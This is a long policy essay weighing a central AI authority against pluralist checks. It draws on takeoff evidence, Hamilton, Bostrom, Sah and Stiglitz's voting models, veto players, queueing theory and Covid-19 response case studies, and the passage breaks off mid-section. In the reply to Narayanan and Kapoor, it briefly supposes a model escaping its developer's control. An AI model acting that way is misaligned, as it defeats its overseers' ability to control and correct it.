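# Would a central AI authority respond faster than many independent checks?

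## The argument that fast AI progress needs a central authority

People who work on AI policy disagree about who should hold the power to stop or restrict frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some would give it to a central authority, meaning one body with the final say over a class of decisions. Examples include a national agency that licenses training runs (the long computations that produce or improve a model), a single state-led AI project, and an international regulator. Others would rather rely on pluralist checks, meaning several actors who each have some power to warn, refuse or stop, with none in command of the others. These actors could include a court that blocks a release, a rival firm that publishes a flaw, or an outside evaluator that reports one. Real arrangements fall somewhere in between. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*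 (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats centralisation as a spectrum, with world trade, under the World Trade Organization, near the centralised end and environmental treaties well towards the other.

One argument for a central authority is that only a single authority could react in time if AI capabilities jump within months or weeks.

### Fast takeoff

Fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months, weeks or less. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage and regards both Good's idea and the present-day version, in which AI systems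 improve their own successors, as speculative. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) takes the possibility more seriously. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Software that could do their work would be easy to copy and run in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these would build better successors in turn.

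The evidence in late 2026 leaves the question open. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. By contrast, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two frontier models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

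These results are compatible, since a tool can greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace them. Takeoff depends on whether faster research produces AI that speeds up research further. Cotra (2026) estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast while compute grows as before, efficiency must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so the effective labour supply must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because the easy discoveries are made first. A naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence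 within a year.

Much depends on that square root and on the word "naively". Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considers a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. The argument for a central authority requires only that takeoff be likely enough to be worth preparing for.

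### The steps of the argument

Stripped down, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Time will be short. Weeks, perhaps days, may separate the first sign of a dangerous capability from serious harm.
2. Agreement among many takes time. Courts hear both sides, legislatures debate and states negotiate.
3. So one body must be able to act alone.

The premise about agreement is the oldest. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), defended the plan for a single American president by arguing that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" mark the proceedings of one man far more than those of any larger number. He thought two magistrates of equal rank would quarrel, even in the worst emergencies. An executive council might be no better, he argued, because differences of opinion alone would make the government weak and slow. Hamilton offered little evidence for these claims, writing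 that the experience of other nations gave little instruction and that he preferred to argue from reason and good sense.

Hamilton limited his case for unity to the executive, though people who cite the passage today tend to leave this out. He thought quick decisions in a legislature do harm more often than good, because disagreement promotes deliberation and checks the excesses of the majority. An AI authority that halted a dangerous training run would be doing what he considered executive work. If it also wrote the licensing rules and judged appeals against them, it would be acting quickly in work where he thought speed unwise.

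Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, applied the same reasoning to counter-terrorism in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). Their argument, which is still about government within one country, is that in an emergency the executive has information, secrecy and speed that judges and legislators lack, so the other branches should defer to it more than in ordinary times.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument to the whole world and gives a reason to think time could be short. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when national interest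 rewards defection. Safety would require closing both gaps, through much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom's critics often miss a qualification made by a commenter in a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, that the strength of the reason for these measures is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also mostly has prevention in mind, and a body that prevents a black ball from being drawn has years to act and needs wide reach more than speed.

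### Replies to each step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise about time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from its effects once hospitals, firms and armies adopt it. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations change slowly, so a jump in capability would not produce an equally sudden jump in consequences. A related essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that evaluations of AI on AI research mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Lorica observes that METR's estimate has the same weakness. But slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. A model could help a criminal attack a power grid, or escape its developer's control, before organisations had widely adopted it.

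The legal theorist Stephen Holmes challenges the premise about agreement. His article "In Case of Emergency" (2009) argues against the view that a government fighting terrorism must loosen its rules. It starts with the emergency room, where doctors and nurses follow drilled protocols even under extreme time pressure, because people in a hurry make predictable mistakes. If Holmes is right, people can spend much of the time that agreement takes before a crisis begins. Hospitals and AI developers could settle in advance who may halt what, and on what signal. The analogy is limited because emergency room staff treat the same injuries every week, while nobody has yet seen a fast takeoff. Still, much of any response, such as whom to call, who confirms the order and how to shut down a computer cluster, is the same whatever the danger.

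The other replies concern the conclusion, which doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The premises imply that somebody must be able to act without waiting for everybody, but not that only one body should have that power. If any of several actors can stop a dangerous process without the others' consent, nobody has to wait for an agreement, though this makes false alarms more likely, where someone acts against a danger that doesn't exist.

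Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central body would be quick, because international institutions have historically been slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut; the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on a 38% cut. Once such a body exists, it can be brittle and may adapt badly to problems outside its original mission. It also gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, which makes it easier to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates or of its political masters. A decentralised system would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once.

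The treaty figures support both sides. They measure how long many states take to agree, which is the delay that advocates of central authority complain about. They don't measure how fast an international regulator could act once founded, and they are barely relevant to a national agency that one parliament could create. But they make it implausible that a world AI authority could be founded during a takeoff, so it would have to exist already. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks of fragmentation. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. With no authority over both ozone and climate treaties, the contradiction lasted for decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends far more on design than on centralisation itself, and mention sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation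 as remedies.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines a more drastic form of centralisation, a merger of the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Pooling their computers might speed up the United States and lengthen its lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the dangerous point between human-level AI and superintelligence. The paper gives several reasons why the merger might not bring these benefits. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and China might centralise in response. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop when stopping mattered most. This last reason does the most damage to the argument from speed,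 because the central authority would have a strong motive not to use its power to stop.

A merger would also leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. The security arguments are more evenly balanced, because one project has fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection but is a more tempting target. Forethought judges centralisation "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. That judgement depends partly on its authors' view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still want one project.

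Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that restricting AI to a few controlled hands creates single points of failure, components or offices whose error or absence disables the whole response. They recommend resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that it can absorb harms nobody foresaw. These defences include better software security, more people able to spot a problem, and more than one institution able to respond. The objection applies even if takeoff is fast, but it is weaker against the kind of harm Bostrom worries about, which only has to happen once.

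### Response time

Both sides tend to talk about speed as if it were one quantity. Response time is the time from the first sign of a danger to an action that limits it, and it has five stages:

- **Noticing:** somebody sees the sign and understands that it may matter.
- **Reporting:** the information reaches a person or body with the power to do something.
- **Deciding:** that person or body chooses what to do.
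- **Acting:** engineers halt the training run, or a company withdraws the model.
- **Correcting:** somebody finds out that the action was mistaken or too small, and changes it.

Hamilton's argument, like most later versions of it, is about the speed of decisions. The value of a faster decision depends on the other stages of the response. Suppose that noticing a danger takes 20 days, reporting it ten, deciding six and acting four, or 40 in total. An authority that decides in one day reduces the total to 35. But if sending every report through the authority's hierarchy adds a week, the total rises to 42, which is slower than before the reform. Where everyone already knows about the danger and the deciders are deadlocked, however, a single authority could eliminate nearly all the delay.

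An information bottleneck is a point through which all reports must pass, so delay or suppression there keeps everyone above it ignorant. The study of Anthropic contains a mild example. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, so readers at least know that something is missing. A central authority could solve this problem by compelling disclosure to itself, but it could become the next bottleneck if nobody outside it were allowed to see the same material.

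Correction matters because a fast response at the earlier stages can be the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Hamilton's argument for unity also applies here. He wrote that when several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to remove. This is a fair point, but it assumes the public can find out what a single decision-maker did.

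### Speed and legitimacy

Whether a central authority would respond faster is a separate question from whether anyone should hold that much power. Hamilton treated the two separately, listing first what gives an executive energy (unity, duration, adequate support and competent powers) and then what makes it safe in a republic (dependence on the people and responsibility to them). He believed unity also made the executive safer, because the public can watch one man more closely than a committee. Posner and Vermeule likewise expect elections and public opinion to restrain a president whom the law does not.

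Forethought is less hopeful about AI, and it argues against a single project more because it would concentrate power than because it would cause delay. The project's charter could include checks and balances, but a sufficiently powerful project might drop them, whereas rival projects constrain each other whether or not they want to. GovAI adds that, with either one project or several, an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and so erode the checks between states, companies and branches of government.

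A reader might therefore accept that a central authority is faster and still reject it, as people accept slow criminal trials for the sake of fairness. Another might think it legitimate but too slow. Past crises can help answer the question of speed, but they can't settle how much delay a society should accept to keep power divided. Speed and legitimacy are connected when mistakes need correcting, because a newspaper, court or rival that can expose an official's mistake both holds the official to account and shortens the time the mistake does harm.

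## How the number of deciders affects speed and error

People use "pluralism" for two arrangements that affect speed in opposite ways. Under independent action, any actor can act without the consent of the rest. A free press works this way because any newspaper can publish a warning, so adding newspapers brings the first warning sooner. Under unanimous consent, nothing happens until every actor agrees. Hamilton's two quarrelling magistrates had to agree in this way, and adding magistrates delays the decision.

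### Five actors and one danger

Suppose five actors can each halt a dangerous training run, and each takes an average of 10 days to notice the danger and act. Suppose also that their response times are independent and exponentially distributed, so an actor who hasn't yet acted always has the same chance, about one in ten, of acting in the next day. Any one actor responds within seven days half the time, but takes more than 20 days about one time in seven.

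A single actor takes 10 days on average to respond. With five working at once, the first response comes after 10/5 = 2 days. Four actors then remain, so the next response takes another 10/4 = 2.5 days, the one after that 10/3 = 3.3, and so on. A majority of three takes 2 + 2.5 + 3.3 = 7.8 days. All five take 22.8 days, and the last actor alone accounts for 10 of them. Many deciders are therefore slower than one if they must all agree, but faster if each can act independently.

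These figures overstate the speed advantage of independent action, though. The first of five actors is quick only because response times vary. If every actor took exactly 10 days, all five would finish together and the rule wouldn't matter. Real actors also share some delays. Suppose all five must wait six days for the same information, such as a developer's test results, and then need four more days each on average. A single actor still takes 10 days on average, but the first of five now takes 6.8. The advantage falls from eight days to about three, and adding more deciders could never reduce the total below six.

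### False alarms and missed dangers

The five actors will also make mistakes. Suppose each wrongly stops a safe run 5% of the time and misses a real danger 20% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop a run, a safe run continues only when all five leave it alone, so they wrongly stop 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of safe runs. If all five must agree to stop a run, they fail to stop 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of dangerous runs.

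| Who must act | Average days, no shared delay | Average days, six of them shared | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single actor | 10 | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 2 | 6.8 | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five | 4.5 | 7.8 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 7.8 | 9.1 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| All five | 22.8 | 15.1 | almost none | 67% |

The columns for time assume that every actor responds in the end, which is generous to unanimous consent. Even so, requiring two or three of the five beats the single actor in every column. That result depends on counting the votes in no time at all. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, warns that coordination "almost always introduces delays", and that these are perhaps costlier when conditions change quickly. If convening the five added four days, three of five would take 11.8 days and be slower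 than the single actor, while two of five would take 8.5 and still be faster. (A stop triggered at a preset level avoids the delay, because the voting happens in advance.)

Sah also gives a formula for the best number of votes to require, given how common the good and bad cases are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how often members err. Suppose one training run in a hundred is dangerous and the error rates are those above. Letting any one of five members stop a run is the best rule only if missing a danger is more than about 3,100 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is between about 40 and 3,100 times as bad, requiring two of the five is better. People who agree on every fact about the actors could still want different rules, because someone who fears human extinction will put the ratio far above 3,100, while someone who fears a bad product launch will put it far below. The formula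 leaves out speed, which favours requiring fewer votes.

Actors can share mistakes as well as delays. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will all make the same errors, so no voting rule will make five more accurate than one.

Whoever acts first may also be a poor judge. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) models deciders who each gather noisy evidence until their belief crosses a threshold. In large groups, the first to decide are those who started closest to a threshold, and they follow their initial bias whatever the truth is. The last to decide do so as if they had started with no bias. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, about half of whom initially leaned the wrong way, the first agent to decide was wrong and the last, which took about a thousand times as long, was right. The effect should be weaker among five actors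 than among thousands, and the model's agents never communicate. But where hundreds of researchers or journalists can each raise an alarm, the first alarm may well come from whoever was already most worried.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) named the two structures. In the simplest version, as Sah later explained it, each structure has two managers who judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the junior manager and then the senior manager approve it. In a polyarchy, either manager can accept a project alone, without knowing whether the other has already rejected it. If each manager independently approves 60% of projects, the hierarchy accepts 36% and the polyarchy 84%.

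Which does better depends on the mistakes managers tend to make. Roughly, if they reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones, the polyarchy does better, because it gives rejected projects a second chance instead of requiring a second approval. Managers in a polyarchy should also be stricter, because nobody will check their approvals and the other manager has already rejected some of the projects they see. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds to the comparison the time that each extra evaluation takes.

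A "project" here can mean launching a model or halting one, and the same institutions can be a hierarchy for one and a polyarchy for the other. If five regulators must all approve a launch, any one of them can prevent it. If five rival companies can each launch alone, a dangerous capability stays off the market only when all five hold back. People who call for more independent actors in AI should therefore specify what those actors could do independently.

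Sah conjectures that strict hierarchies are especially bad at judging unfamiliar ideas. Almost all the major office equipment companies, with the exception of Xerox, failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on option pricing, but one of them reconsidered, and the paper became a classic. A warning about a new kind of danger is also unfamiliar, so its author would do better with several places to take it. However, these examples are memorable successes, and nobody counts the bad ideas that a second journal accepted after the first rejected them.

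Sah also argues that centralisation makes results vary more. If investment managers are drawn at random from the same pool, one manager with all the money will earn the same return on average as ten with a tenth each, but the results will swing much more. Sah thinks centralised political authority works in a similar way, with Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew at one extreme and Uganda under Idi Amin at the other. He doubts that choosing leaders with great care, as the Chinese civil service did for two thousand years, solves the problem, because candidates learn to pass the tests and the qualities a society needs change faster than its methods of selection. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the problem continues over time, because a poor manager who appoints many successors tends to appoint poor ones. If one very bad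 decision about AI could do permanent damage, this variation is a serious drawback, even if a central authority is better on average.

### Acting too readily and not acting at all

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody, a harmful step becomes more likely as the number of actors grows. Each actor estimates the step's value with some error. If the true value is negative, most will hold back, but a single actor who overestimates it can still go ahead. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N actors takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In their example the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, which makes p about 16%. The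 chance of a mistake is then about 50% with four actors and 58% with five, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same formula gave the 23% false alarms above, so independent stopping suffers from the curse too. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when the step is irreversible. A developer can usually restart a training run that somebody halted by mistake, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are on the internet. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against letting every developer decide alone what to release than against letting several bodies order a stop. The reverse problem arises when any one actor can spoil something that needs everyone's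 cooperation, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto.

One remedy is to let a single member of the group decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. This removes the group's bias towards action but doesn't protect anyone from that member's own errors. A majority vote also removes the bias, and in Bostrom and colleagues' five-actor model it did nearly as well as an all-knowing judge. Actors who can't communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting. Actors can also deliberate first, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on guidelines. So the curse is a reason for actors to consult each other before taking irreversible steps, and a central authority is only one way to make them do so.

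One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which described the hopeless American military position in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may just remember the dissenters whose actions turned out well. They also accept that more conformity could make things worse where other pressures already suppress independent action. An employee who has a worrying test result but is bound by a secrecy agreement seems to face such pressure.

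Groups can also fail in the opposite way, when each member waits for another to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* defines it as the tendency of each bystander at an emergency to be less inclined to help when more bystanders are present. Game theorists study it as the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to protect everyone but loses something by acting. Suppose a volunteer loses a fifth of what each actor would lose if nobody acted. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of two actors volunteers 80% of the time, and nobody does in 4% of cases. With five actors, each volunteers 33% of the time, and nobody does in 13% of cases.

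*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support only half of this. People do volunteer less in larger groups, but the chance that somebody volunteers typically does not fall. Still, the two-day response in the five-actor example depends on each actor trying as hard as it would alone. That assumption is optimistic if a warning could ruin a company's relations with its customers, or an evaluator's relations with the company.

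### Veto players

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the harder change becomes. Before 1987, European Community governments in practice made laws by unanimity, so each had a veto. After the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

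Tsebelis argues that simply counting veto players is unreliable, because one whose views lie between those of the existing players makes no difference. Any change that satisfies them satisfies the newcomer too. For example, a French president is hardly a check on the parliamentary majority unless they come from opposing sides. Similarly, five AI regulators who have the same training, answer to the same politicians and rely on the same sources of information may be little more of a check than one.

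Whether vetoes are dangerous depends on the default. If a company may continue a training run until the regulators agree to stop it, each extra veto can prolong the danger. If the company needs their agreement before it starts, each extra veto adds protection but also delays harmless work. Tsebelis takes no side between stability and change because which one people want depends on whether they like the status quo.

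Too few vetoes can also cause trouble. *Institutions and Investors* (2003), on the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, argues for a U-shaped relationship between the number of veto players and policy risk for investors. Governments with many veto players could not adapt, and those with very few could change policy so easily that nobody trusted them to keep a promise. The effect of vetoes may also depend on the stage of a response. Jahn (2022), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, found that central governments met little opposition when they imposed the first Covid-19 lockdowns, but that veto players strongly influenced how governments lifted them. If that pattern is general, formal vetoes may affect later corrections more than the initial decision.

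### Queues

So far the actors have had one danger to deal with. A real office receives a stream of reports, and a report may spend most of its time waiting in a queue. In the simplest model, reports arrive at random and one office handles them in turn. The average time from a report's arrival to its completion is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose an office can handle one report a day. If one arrives every two days on average, each report takes an average of two days. At 0.9 arrivals a day the average is 10 days, and at 0.99 it is 100. If arrivals reach one a day, the backlog grows without limit. An office that seemed quick in an ordinary year can therefore become very slow after a modest rise in workload.

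If five offices that each receive 0.9 reports a day merge into one that works five times as fast, the merged office receives 4.5 reports a day and can handle five. A report then takes an average of 1/(5 − 4.5) = 2 days instead of 10. Most of the gain comes from sharing one queue. If the merged office had five clerks who each still needed a day per report, the average would be about 2.5 days. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that with separate queues, one server can sit idle while another has a backlog.

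This is a good argument for centralisation, as long as staffing grows with the task. If the merger saved money by cutting capacity from 5 to 4.6 reports a day, the average time would return to 10 days. With a capacity of 4, the office would fall further behind every day. A merged office also needs proportionally less spare capacity, which saves staff in normal times but leaves it more vulnerable in a crisis. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues discuss a square-root rule, under which spare capacity needs to grow only with the square root of the workload. Ten offices with enough work for ten people each might need about 32 extra people between them, while one office with work for 100 might need 10. But the rule is designed for random ups and downs. If AI incidents rose by a fifth everywhere at once, the merged office would have too few people to keep up, while the ten separate offices could still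 cope.

Pooling can also fail because of how people behave, which the mathematics leaves out. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* examined patient records from an emergency department between 2007 and 2010. When each physician had a separate queue, average waits were 9% shorter and average stays 17% shorter than under a shared queue. Interviews and observation suggested that physicians with their own patients took more responsibility for moving them through the department. The study covered only one department, but the gain came from the people closest to the work managing it themselves, which is part of what Friedrich Hayek meant by the value of local knowledge.

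### How to read a case

The models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, which can only be tested against past crises. But people choose which crises to study, and their choices can mislead. Sah complains that writers cited South Korea and Singapore to prove that centralised authority speeds development, when most developing countries of the period had equally centralised governments and did badly. Tsebelis adds, in a note to his earlier article on veto players, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), that a larger sample doesn't fix this if the cases that exist differ from those that could have existed. Famous crises are a skewed sample too. People seldom write histories of dangers that an engineer removed the day after noticing them, so the record probably makes every kind of institution look slower than it is.

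Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because countries differ in much besides who decides. A study of 188 countries, *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns who responded more quickly to the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found that democracies imposed lockdowns faster than autocracies. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *Institutional and cultural determinants of speed of government responses during COVID-19 pandemic*, measured how fast restrictions tightened and found no significant effect of democracy. They did find that governments in more collectivist countries moved faster, especially where people trusted them. Someone who compared countries without accounting for culture could easily mistake its effects for those of the system of government.

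A fast central building project is also weak evidence that a central authority would be quick to stop a training run. A bomb or a vaccine is ready only when its slowest essential part is, so an authority that can move money and people to that part may save years. Stopping a single training run takes only one actor with access to the switch. But independent action is fast only where one actor's decision is enough. If five companies were each running the same dangerous process and could halt only their own, the danger would last until the slowest had acted, which takes 22.8 days on average in the example above. An authority that took 10 days to decide and could then switch off all five at once would be much faster.

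## Covid-19: late warnings, one faulty test, and which governments acted sooner

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, three days after it began treating the new coronavirus as a national emergency. People who favour central authority often cite that speed, but the first known patients had fallen ill in early December, about seven weeks before the lockdown. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, point out that comparisons of political systems mostly start once the response is under way, and so leave out the weeks in which a government has to discover the problem.

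### How Wuhan's warnings failed to reach Beijing

China had already tried to fix this weakness. During the 2003 epidemic of SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus, local governments hid outbreaks, and reports moved up one level at a time, once a month. In January 2004 the central government launched an online system to bypass local governments. When a hospital entered a case, the system alerted the district's disease control centre, and officials in Beijing could see the entry in a national database. In 2013 the country's top health official told legislators that average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020). In spring 2019 Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), said he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen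 again, according to Yang's *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). That July, officials rehearsed the arrival of a new coronavirus from abroad.

China CDC ran the database for reporting cases but couldn't make anyone use it. Doctors couldn't enter cases themselves, because each hospital had a designated office for that, and the rule that hospitals must report unknown infectious diseases within two hours had no legal force. A 2007 law had put local governments in charge of every health emergency below the highest of four levels. They decided how serious an emergency was and when to warn the public. The reasoning was that a city could coordinate its departments faster than the health authorities could. Lv and colleagues explain that city leaders gave Wuhan's health officials binding orders and controlled their promotions, while the national health authorities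 could only advise them.

In late December, doctors began reporting unusual pneumonia cases to their hospitals, which telephoned the local disease control centre instead of using the online system. On 30 December the city's health commission told hospitals to email their cases to it by four that afternoon. Gao Fu learned of the outbreak from social media the same day. In early January a confirmed case could enter the national system only after the Wuhan commission and then the Hubei provincial commission had approved it. The city also refused to confirm a case unless the patient had been exposed to the Huanan seafood market, a condition it had added to the national experts' criteria. That ruled out many patients whose cases would have shown that the virus was passing from person to person.

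Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases between 5 and 17 January. The city's legislature and then the province's held their annual meetings from 6 to 17 January, and local leaders' careers depended on social stability and economic growth. On 15 January the head of the National Health Commission reportedly suggested restricting gatherings and travel out of the city. The city went ahead with its New Year tourism campaign, and on 18 January a model housing district held its annual banquet.

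Local officials also blocked other sources of information. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned colleagues in a private chat group on 30 December, and on 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. Ai Fen, who ran a hospital emergency department, was also reprimanded. Almendron's *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19* reports that a provincial official told a company to stop sequencing samples from Wuhan, and that local officials accompanied visiting experts so closely that the experts reportedly couldn't talk freely to doctors on the emergency and infectious disease wards.

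An information bottleneck like this is worse than a delay, because people waiting for late reports at least know that they are waiting. Beijing received reassuring figures on time every day, so it had no such warning.

The bottleneck doesn't explain the whole delay, though. According to Yang, when officials met in Wuhan on New Year's Eve, the authorities already had several genetic sequences of the virus from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing. Yang thinks officials and experts misread their data because they relied too heavily on the theory that people were catching the virus from animals at the market. The Wall Street Journal found that national officials also forbade anyone to publish research on the virus without approval. A team in Shanghai posted the genome on 11 January, about eleven days after the meeting, and the first test protocol was available two days later.

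Wuhan officials could keep patients out of the Chinese database, but much of the correction came from places they didn't control. Experts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen recognised early that the virus might spread between people. In mid-January, epidemiologists from Hong Kong and Taiwan visited Wuhan and asked pointed questions about particular cases, and Thailand and Japan found infected travellers.

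Supporters of central authority can fairly reply that this was a failure of local power. Lv and colleagues partly agree, and one remedy they suggest is to give the national health authorities binding power over disease reporting and connect hospital records to the reporting system so that it can detect outbreaks automatically. But they think incentives matter more than the level of government, and they warn that the Party's interests might influence a national agency. The local officials who hid the outbreak were also protecting their standing with the superiors who decided their promotions, so a stronger central government might have made them even less willing to report bad news.

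China's reforms since then have strengthened the centre while adding ways around the bottleneck. A revised infectious disease law, in effect since September 2025, extends to diseases of unknown cause, so officials needn't identify a germ before acting. It also adds protection for people who report outbreaks. Provinces must now offer hotlines and apps for the public to report clues, and a scheme announced in February 2026 rewards whoever reports a major outbreak first. Xi Jinping had called for reform in February 2020, more than five years before the main laws passed. Yang argues that the government learned slowly while it was committed to zero-Covid, a policy whose legitimacy rested on its success.

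### What three weeks cost

Beijing moved very fast once it had decided. Other cities in Hubei announced similar lockdowns over the next few days (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*). *SARS-Cov-2 trajectory predictions and scenario simulations from a global perspective* estimates that the average number of people each patient infected in Wuhan fell from about 7 on 23 January to 1.1 on 7 February. The first figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2.6 to 14.7.

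*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai et al., 2020) simulated the spread of the virus between Chinese cities under different policies. Without any restrictions, China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February. Starting the same restrictions one week earlier would have reduced cases by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

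Those three percentages are roughly what we would expect if cases doubled every five days, so they depend heavily on how fast the virus was spreading. In another model, cited in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, five more days of delay would have tripled the epidemic, which implies doubling about every three days. On either estimate, a single day of delay would have made the epidemic substantially larger.

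The three-week figure is best read as an upper limit. Restrictions would have had to begin on 2 January, when Wuhan had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and probably no government would have closed a large city on that evidence. Starting one or two weeks earlier is more plausible. The city was reporting no new cases during that period, so honest reports might have saved that much time. A faster decision after 20 January could have saved at most three days.

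### The American test

In the United States, the delay came from a test. During a declared emergency, a laboratory needed an authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, before using a new test on patients. The laboratory had to show that its test could detect the virus, but few laboratories could obtain samples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, normally gets samples and an authorisation first. The FDA authorised the CDC's test on 4 February 2020, one day after receiving the complete application. It authorised no other test until 29 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

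The CDC released a faulty test kit even though a final quality check on 6 February suggested that it could fail 33% of the time (NPR, *CDC Report*, 2020). By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported problems with one of the kit's components, and by 12 February, 26 had.

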